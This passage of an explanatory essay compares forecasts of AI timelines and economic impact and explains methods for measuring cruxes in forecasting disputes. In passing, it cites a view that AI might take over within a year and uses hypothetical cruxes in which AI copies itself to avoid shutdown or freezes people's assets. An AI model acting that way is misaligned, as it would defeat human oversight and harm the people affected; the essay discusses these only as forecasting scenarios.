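Economists have applied similar reasoning to whole countries. The best-known calculation is by Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital) within ten years. To do this, he estimated the share of the economy's work that AI would affect and multiplied it by the average saving.

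| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models can do in each occupation |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the costs of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs on each such task | 27% | The average of two experiments, in office writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | about 53% | Industry data |

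The first two factors give 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying by the other two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the decade estimate to about 0.53%, because the two experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones.

Acemoglu multiplied four numbers together, so moderate changes to several of them change the result greatly. If AI could help with half of all tasks, half of those were worth automating, and AI halved the labour cost of each, the gain would be 6.6%, ten times his estimate. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into his formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. The formula is therefore compatible with a small effect or a fairly large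 one. Acemoglu's inputs describe the language models of about 2023, except for the share of tasks worth automating, which comes from a different kind of AI.

Later estimates have mostly been higher, though they don't all measure the same thing. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated in September 2025 that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. That November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used 100,000 conversations to estimate how much time Claude saved people. It calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if the whole economy adopted the models available then over ten years. The calculation left out the time people spend checking Claude's work. In January 2026, Anthropic cut the figure to roughly one percentage point after allowing for tasks at which Claude fails.

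An extra 1.8 points a year would roughly double America's recent rate of productivity growth, a very large change by historical standards but a very small one compared with those in *AI 2027*. But none of these calculations accounts for AI that gets much better, whether by taking over AI research or for any other reason. They suggest that AI of roughly the present kind will produce gradual growth, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues could accept, but they cannot show whether much more powerful AI is about to replace it.

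### Could AI do the adopting itself?

Managers and engineers took a generation to redesign factories around the electric motor. Proponents of a fast takeoff expect strong AGI, unlike the motor, to do much of the redesign itself. Steve Newman of Second Thoughts adds on their behalf that only some firms need to move quickly. A start-up, or a country with few rules, could adopt AI first and drive slower competitors out of business, as Uber did when it ignored taxi laws.

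Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will become "drop-in replacements" for workers. They think a firm would still have to run careful trials, decide which work to hand over and build ways to catch mistakes. They expect market pressure to make firms do this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors to be good business. They cite OpenAI's practice of sending engineers to customers as evidence that better models do not remove the need for such work. At the tractor maker John Deere, for example, these engineers help farmers use AI for tasks such as deciding how much pesticide to apply.

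*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the related argument that people too easily dismiss the obstacles to AI adoption by pointing to competitive pressure. AI companies already have strong incentives to get their systems permitted and adopted, partly to justify what they spend, but they still have to get through court cases, compliance checks, old computer systems and political opposition.

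This answer is persuasive where somebody else, such as a court, has to give permission. It is less persuasive about knowledge that nobody has written down. Strong AGI could presumably learn this as new employees do, by watching and asking, but in every department at once. OpenAI's use of visiting engineers shows only that the AI of 2025 could not yet do this by itself. New firms also pose a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Much of the delay in electrification came from owners who already had a working steam factory, whereas a firm that starts with AI has no older system to replace. Safety rules would slow such firms in medicine or aviation, but many other industries, such as advertising and software, have few rules of this kind.

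### What would show them wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI within a decade, or recursive self-improvement, would count against their view. They do not expect self-improvement soon, because AI already does a good deal of AI research and its role has grown gradually. But in an essay on why they do not regard AGI as a milestone, they allow that self-improvement might be possible and might speed up progress in AI methods without limit. They would then expect some sudden effects on society, even if wide diffusion took longer. They want early warning systems for self-improvement.

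This concession is larger than it may look, because if better methods could never remove the outside obstacles, even unlimited self-improvement would not change their forecast. By granting that self-improvement might change it, they accept that capabilities matter at some point, so the disagreement is partly about where that point lies. They also think that if they are wrong, they will probably be broadly wrong rather than slightly wrong, because the parts of their view depend on one another.

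Slow economic change so far does little to settle whether AI will diffuse gradually or take off fast. In May 2026, proponents of gradual diffusion cited Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. This counts against predictions of an immediate collapse in office work, but it is weak evidence against Kokotajlo and Lifland, who also expect slow diffusion until strong AGI is close. Both views predict similar statistics until then, and by the time the statistics differed, it would be late to act on them.

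The framework is also hard to refute because they state it so broadly. In the guide they call their thesis almost a tautology, and they say that anyone who shares their picture of a long chain of steps from capability to impact has accepted the thesis, whatever effects AI turns out to have. The forecast that transformation will take decades is a separate and much bolder claim, since someone could share that picture and still expect AI to move through the steps quickly.

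Some of their predictions are easier to check. They say diffusion will stay slow in work where errors have serious consequences, so they would be wrong if hospitals or courts began handing important decisions to new models within a year or two of release. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In a conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

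For the longer term, they are turning the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early warning system that would show when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. They say such a result would challenge their thesis much more than an ordinary model release, because only obstacles outside the AI would remain to slow the change.

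## How far apart the forecasts are, and the views in between

The labels "fast" and "slow" each bundle several forecasts together, and people who reject one of them often accept the rest.

### Five separate forecasts

Weinberg traces the dispute to the assumptions that AI can speed up its own development enormously and that it can then control enough of the physical world to transform the economy quickly. Forecasters disagree about at least five variables: when strong AGI arrives, how fast progress is after AI takes over AI research, how long social effects take to follow capability, how high economic growth goes, and whether the change begins in AI research or across the whole economy.

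Even people who take early AGI seriously disagree about how long its effects would take to arrive. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, expects AI to outperform the best experts at any remote computer task by the early 2030s. She thinks physical work could be automated within a year or two after that. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave a 25% chance in Astral Codex Ten that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader who wanted to bet against him took his central scenario to allow up to ten years before AI actually did half of those jobs. If the reader understood him correctly, Alexander expects considerable diffusion lag.

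Two other positions combine the variables differently. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the company Mechanize, expect explosive growth, but later than the *AI 2027* side does and from automation across the economy. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for a "slow takeoff", meaning one that lasts years.

| Variable | Fast takeoff (*AI 2027*) | Gradual diffusion (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Broad automation (Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett) | Slow takeoff (Christiano in 2018) |
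|---|---|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI arrives | Within a few years | Not within a decade; no date | After several decades (Erdil in 2025) | No particular date |
| Progress once AI does AI research | Superintelligence within months or a few years | Limited by the need for real-world use | Limited by compute and data | Very fast in the end, after years of visible acceleration |
| Delay before social effects | Short, because AI does much of the adapting | Decades | Fairly short; effects build up as AI learns more kinds of work | Short |
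| Economic growth | Far above past rates | Like that from earlier general-purpose technologies | Perhaps 30% a year | World output doubles in four years, then in one |
| Where change starts | AI research, in a few companies | Each industry, at its own pace | Across the economy | Across the economy |

### People who accept parts of both

Erdil and Barnett made the case for broad automation in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They argued that doing a researcher's whole job takes many different abilities, such as keeping a long project on course and coping with the unexpected. By the time AI had all of these abilities, it could also do most other jobs, and firms would already be using it for many of them. They therefore expected research to be among the later jobs that AI took over completely, and most of AI's economic value to come from ordinary work.

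They expect very high growth because AI could remove a limit that every economy has had so far. A country can build factories quickly, but it cannot quickly produce more adults to work in them. If chips and robots could do the work, a country could use its output to make more of them, which would produce still more output. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed this argument in 2023, considering growth about ten times faster than today's. That is around 30% a year, which would double an economy in a little over two and a half years. They found such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

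Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so his "slow" world would still change faster than any in history. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because, before anyone builds an extraordinarily useful AI, someone will probably build a slightly less useful one, and people will put that one to work. By his test, *AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff, because superintelligence arrives before its economy has had such a four-year doubling.

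His recent views suggest that the word "slow" should not reassure readers much. In November 2026 he told an interviewer that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon and might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. He called for a pause until developers had far better alignment and security. World output has not nearly doubled in the past four years, so a takeover on that timetable would not meet his own definition of a slow takeoff.

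Some economists accept that progress has sped up but question the cause. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano examined the recent acceleration at Anthropic and found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis leaves open how much AI itself contributed. If AI is speeding up its own development, each advance could bring the next one sooner. But if the acceleration comes mostly from faster growth in spending, progress should slow when companies can no longer raise their spending so quickly.

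Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews can produce an incoherent one, because the parts of each depend on one another. This is a fair criticism of some mixtures. For example, a person might forecast strong AGI by 2028 but expect people to supervise it for decades on the grounds that AI learns new tasks poorly. Strong AGI by definition learns at least as well as top humans, so that reason for supervision would no longer apply. Splitting the difference between two dates has a similar problem, because someone who settles on 2038 this way hasn't explained what would hold AI back until then.

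The warning applies less to the people described above. Christiano's position is consistent because usefulness can grow gradually and still grow fast. Imas and Garicano make a claim about causes, which someone on either side could accept. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett can consistently expect real-world obstacles to delay strong AGI but not to restrain growth for long afterwards. However, their forecast requires courts, hospitals and regulators to let AI into most kinds of work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about institutions count against it as much as against *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave some room for a middle position. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they allow that their framework might remain helpful if progress to strong AGI is gradual, though they don't try to predict what happens once it is reached.

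### The latest numbers and what they measure

The fastest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) covers a broader range of opinion. It regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's AGI dates. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. More than 1,000 of them took part in its December 2024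 survey, published in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives their answer to a question about mathematics.

| Forecasters and date | What has to happen | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
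| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One "weakly general" system passes several tests of conversation, reasoning, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One general system passes harder tests, including a long adversarial conversation and the assembly of a model car | October 2032 |
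| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that affordable AI on the market outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous unsolved mathematical problem | About 2054 |

Wording alone can move a forecast by years. On Metaculus, the harder definition of general AI adds about four years. AI Impacts found a much larger effect in its 2023 survey of researchers. Their combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do the same for every occupation. A machine that can do all the tasks in a job can presumably do the job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how people respond to the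 question.

However, definitions do not explain most of the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP. The AI Futures Project gives a much earlier date even though its definition requires more ability. Its AI must beat top experts, while LEAP requires only AI that is better than the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. LEAP's definition is stricter in other respects. The AI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date. These conditions might add several years, but they seem unlikely to add twenty.

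The question depends on a majority of panellists agreeing that AGI exists, so each panellist must also guess what the others will think. Such questions can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic who writes as titotal explained that it had misread a similar question about the panel's future opinion.

Each group also leaves out some ways AGI might come late. The AI Futures Project now assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so its dates don't account for regulation or pauses. LEAP's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by the median date gives only a 40% chance by 2050, so the date by which AGI is more likely than not would be somewhat later. This estimate is rough because the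 two medians may come from different people.

The experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting. But a planner who took only the date 2050 from the survey would miss the 25% chance that the median expert gives to AGI arriving before about 2039, again assuming it comes this century.

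On LEAP's questions about social effects, the experts fall between the two camps. The panel ranks AI on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts give a 35% chance that AI will rank at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The most likely single level is the one that includes electricity, Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison, but the experts give the two higher levels the same combined chance of 35%.

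Their forecasts about companies are more modest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the share of new hires with no more than a year's experience at the 15 largest technology companies to stay at about 7% through 2040, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. That rise of about 40% in five years would be unremarkable for a successful industry and far too small for a takeoff.

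### How the *AI 2027* writers changed their dates

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning the team thought there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. The team then moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
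|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Early 2026 | AI takes over all coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | AI takes over all coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows are not all comparable. Taking over all the coding is easier than replacing researchers, and strong AGI is harder than either. The team had also never made clear whether its older forecasts allowed for government intervention. In August 2026, it settled on dates that assume no intervention.

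Kokotajlo and Lifland attributed the delay in 2025 to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding about twice as fast, which is a gain of 1 over coding without AI. He thought the gain was doubling every five months and that AI would take over all coding when the gain reached about 19, making coding 20 times as fast. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest figure he considers plausible, the date would move to the spring of 2030. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which the team based partly on what Anthropic's employees reported about their own productivity.

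In November a report by METR changed their minds. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

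The speed-up of 1.7 covers all progress, including progress from more compute, whereas the multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress and AI speeds up nothing else, algorithms would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts reality five months ahead of the scenario.

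They then projected the arrival of a superhuman researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave the second half of 2027, employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028, and the full model gave February 2027 using only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. Most of these methods depend on evidence from Anthropic, so the fairly close agreement between the dates is weaker confirmation than it seems. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

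Outsiders cannot check the most important part of this evidence. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret what METR saw. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Compounding is a large assumption. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have changed their forecasts months earlier because the companies had already described their pace.

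In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the forecasters are still far too optimistic about AI's ability to do real work. Using OpenAI's and Google's own data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* projections overestimated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold.

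*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, found that every kind of forecaster it compared had shortened its AGI estimates in recent years. It also found none of the forecasts especially reliable, so the widespread shift towards earlier dates shows only that AI surprised people and does not show that the new dates are right.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

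Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own *AI 2027* scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, dividing the actual progress on each measure by the progress they had predicted. Across all the measures, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

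Second Thoughts objected that this average gave too much weight to test scores and data-centre construction. The measure most relevant to a takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the writers' own estimate of that was only 17% of what they had predicted. A reply under the article pointed out that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in *AI 2027*.

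The overall grade rose to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. METR's later estimate, if correct, moved research speed from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within a year, so a grade at one time is a poor guide to later grades. The writers' forecasts of politics and public opinion were less accurate. They had expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen as far as they know, and they call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error. The survey they had chosen to measure that attention showed no increase, but they think AI has become much more prominent and that they may have picked the wrong survey.

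LEAP's panellists have mostly erred in the other direction, underestimating progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. The error is smaller than it sounds, because the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

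But the same thing happened on other measures. METR's time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion by July. In mathematics, AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, nearly three decades before the date forecast in AI Impacts' survey, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof.

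Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, also underestimated several of these results, which he says was partly because he doubted that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Like most forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. So the panel has been too cautious about capabilities and revenue, but its forecasts for the economy as a whole have been about right so far. Both camps expected little economic change this early.

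Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was much less accurate about social effects than about technology. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to reshape politics and divide the internet into separate ideological territories. According to Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* writers has since acknowledged that AI propaganda proved less effective than feared. Kokotajlo could predict the technology by extending trends in computing and investment, but he had no comparable trend for how millions of people would respond to propaganda. He regards *AI 2027* as more speculative than the 2021 scenario because, after about two years of fairly ordinary progress, it tries to describe an intelligence explosion.

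## How to find and measure a crux

Most forecasters in this dispute know what the other side predicts and keep their own forecasts anyway. This is odd, because when two well-informed people study the same question and reach different answers, at least one has probably missed something, and neither can be sure it was the other.

### Why disagreement ought to shrink

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann formalized this idea by proving that, under certain conditions, two people who know each other's probabilities for an event must assign it the same probability.

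Suppose Ann and Ben both think an event is 50% likely. Each privately receives a report that is right 80% of the time, and the errors in the two reports are independent. Ann's report predicts the event, so she moves to 80%. Ben's predicts the opposite, so he moves to 20%. They tell each other only these two numbers, from which each can work out what the other's report predicted. The reports are equally reliable, so they cancel out and both people return to 50%. The result isn't always the average of the two numbers. If both reports had predicted the event, Ann and Ben would each have moved to 80%, and then to about 94% on hearing the other's number.

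In harder cases, one exchange may not be enough. The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that two people who keep announcing and revising their forecasts will agree after a limited number of rounds, even if they never explain their reasons.

Aumann's proof has three main conditions. Both people must start with the same prior, the probability they would give before seeing any evidence. Both must revise it correctly as evidence comes in. And their forecasts must be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's forecast, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

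All three conditions fail in arguments about AI. The starting points differ. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) compared people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the more worried group started from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Each group also largely distrusted the other's analysis. Someone who thinks a forecast of 2028 comes from spending too much time with AI researchers will learn little about AI from it. And sometimes there is no number to exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, attach no probabilities to their median outcome.

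So the theorem doesn't show that anyone is being unreasonable, but it does suggest which disagreements will be stubborn. Two people can share their evidence if that is why they differ, but if they differ because of their starting points, they need new evidence that those starting points predict differently. They can use a good crux to work out where to look for it.

### Ways of looking for cruxes

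Duncan Sabien described the simplest procedure in *Double Crux* (2016), when he worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that ran workshops on reasoning. It needs only two people who want to find out which of them is wrong:

1. They state the disagreement precisely enough to be sure they really have one.
2. Each person lists their own cruxes.
3. They compare lists and look for a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and that would change either person's mind. This shared claim is the double crux.
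4. They imagine the claim settled each way and check that they would in fact change their minds.
5. They argue about that claim instead of the original one, and repeat the process if it depends on a further claim.

Sabien's example is a disagreement about school uniforms. One person supports them because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. The other opposes them and doubts they have this effect. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning they were wrong about the effect, they can stop arguing about uniforms in general and look for studies of how pupils treat one another.

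The support for double crux comes mainly from people who have taught and used it, not from controlled trials. It also works best when a belief depends on one or two claims, which is rarely true of a forecast about AI. *The Crux List*, a long catalogue of questions about whether people will lose control of AI, describes many disagreements that affect one another. Different people emphasise different ones, and the list finds "no compact central disagreement".

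Adversarial collaboration is a more formal method, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed as an alternative to the angry exchanges of replies in academic journals. He set out a protocol with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Two scientists who disagree design a study together, with a neutral arbiter. Before they collect any data, each writes down which results would change their mind and how they would interpret results they didn't expect. The arbiter keeps this record so nobody can later misremember what they predicted. The scientists accept in advance that the first study will probably be inconclusive, and each may propose another.

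Results have been mixed. Kahneman and Hertwig tested whether people stop making a common mistake about probability when a question uses frequencies instead of percentages, but they still disagreed about how to interpret the findings. A later collaboration went better. Kahneman had found that daily happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. With Mellers as their arbiter, they reanalysed Killingsworth's data and reported in *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023) that happiness levels off only among the least happy people. It helped that the data they needed already existed, whereas the data for 2035 do not.

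Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, has adapted the method to questions like this. Participants can't run an experiment, so they forecast how they would react to future events. In a 2023 project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran with him, one person from each side met on a video call every two weeks. Each summarised the other's view, then they looked for cruxes together. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions, on which each participant spent about ten minutes, and chose a few for about an hour's work each. The two sides hardly converged, but the project produced a way to measure cruxes.

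Conditional trees start from interviews instead of arguments. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked the ultimate question, how likely AI was to bring the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewer then asked for an event that the person thought was at least 10% likely and that would change this probability a good deal. That event became a fork in the tree. The person could then suppose that it had happened and name a later event that would matter in that case and was at least 10% likely within that branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, with dates ranging from 2030 to 2070. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

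To test the method, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. For questions resolving later, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant.

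This evidence is encouraging but not very strong. Only eight people rated the questions, many of them very quickly, and the websites had not been trying to find questions of this kind. The best interview question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response, provided only about 6% of the information that a perfect question would. The method is also slow and expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that future users write only one or two questions per interview. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public. It pairs each with the ultimate question, so visitors can forecast the outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

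Planners can rarely learn enough from a single question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic to use clusters of questions, whose answers together give early signs of which scenario is unfolding.

### Making a question resolvable

A question is resolvable if people who otherwise disagree would accept the same answer. It needs a date, a threshold, a source and someone to decide doubtful cases.

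The answer to "Will the world economy grow by 15% in a year before 2070?" could be yes merely because the economy was recovering from a collapse. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore required output to be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year since 1960. They named the World Bank as the source, with a panel of experts as the fallback if it had no figures. They also said to assume, if humanity died out, that one worker survived and made one product of minimal value.

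Vague worries need thresholds too. An expert might fear that AI will take control of people's lives through bureaucracy. McCaslin and colleagues turned this fear into a list of events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. For example, AI systems might freeze assets belonging to at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but two people can check whether one has been met without first agreeing on what control means.

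Forecasters usually find gaps in a question's wording only once they start work. One question in the 2023 project was about two AI disasters within three years, the second much worse than the first. After forecasting had begun, the organisers had to explain that drone attacks in Ukraine would not count, since similar violence could have happened without advanced AI. A week later they added that a fall in a company's market value did not count as "damage".

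A question can also resolve on a technicality. In 1984 a company published a book of prose and poetry by a computer program called Racter, largely because a computer had written it. A question about when an AI would first publish a book would have resolved then, decades before any program could write a coherent novel. Such flukes are less likely if the question requires several successes, or a result that people pay for without knowing an AI produced it.

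### Value of information

A resolvable question may still be a poor crux. Rosenberg and colleagues compare questions by their value of information, which is how much a person can expect to learn about the ultimate question from each answer. They write U for the ultimate question and C for the possible crux. P(U) is the probability a person gives to U now, and P(U|C) is the probability the person would give it if C happened.

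In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, her forecast of catastrophe would rise to 28%. These three numbers determine a fourth, because her present forecast has to be the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

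P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

So if C doesn't happen, her forecast must fall to about 15.7%.

People often break this rule without noticing. One sceptic in the project gave catastrophe a tiny probability, then said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upwards. He realised that his forecast was therefore already too low, and raised it tenfold. Similarly, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%.

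The measure itself comes from a way of scoring forecasts. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. If Alice moves from an old forecast p to a better one q, she can expect her score to improve by:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

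VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Logarithms to base 10 give the figures in the report.

| | C happens | C does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| How likely Alice thinks this is | 35% | 65% |
| Her forecast of U afterwards | 28% | 15.7% |
| Expected gain in log score | 0.0080 | 0.0027 |
| Gain multiplied by likelihood | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0045, which is the mutual information between C and U. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the most Alice could learn, which is the answer to U itself. For someone who gives U a 20% chance, the answer would provide about 0.217, and Alice's crux provides 2.08% of that.

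A question that would raise her forecast by eight points therefore removes only about a fiftieth of her uncertainty, though it was still about as informative as the better questions the worried group found. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. This seems reasonable for rare disasters, but for a forecast near 50%, people may care more about the change in percentage points.

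The value of information is low when an event would change a forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. If AI caused the two worsening disasters in their question, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic gave that event only a 0.25% chance, so expected to learn almost nothing from the question. There are green flags as well, such as an accepted theoretical solution to the problem of making AI share human goals, which would cut the worried group's median forecast to 2%.

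People often call red flags cruxes, and for some purposes they should. A government designing an alarm system wants to know which events would change everyone's mind, however unlikely those events are. But two forecasters who want to narrow their disagreement by 2030 do better with events that might happen by then.

### Value of discrimination

A question can teach two people a great deal without bringing them any closer. The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question can be expected to narrow the gap between them. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by asking how much Alice's log score would improve if she adopted Bob's forecast and Bob was right, and then adding the same figure for Bob. If their forecasts are a and b, the sum comes to:

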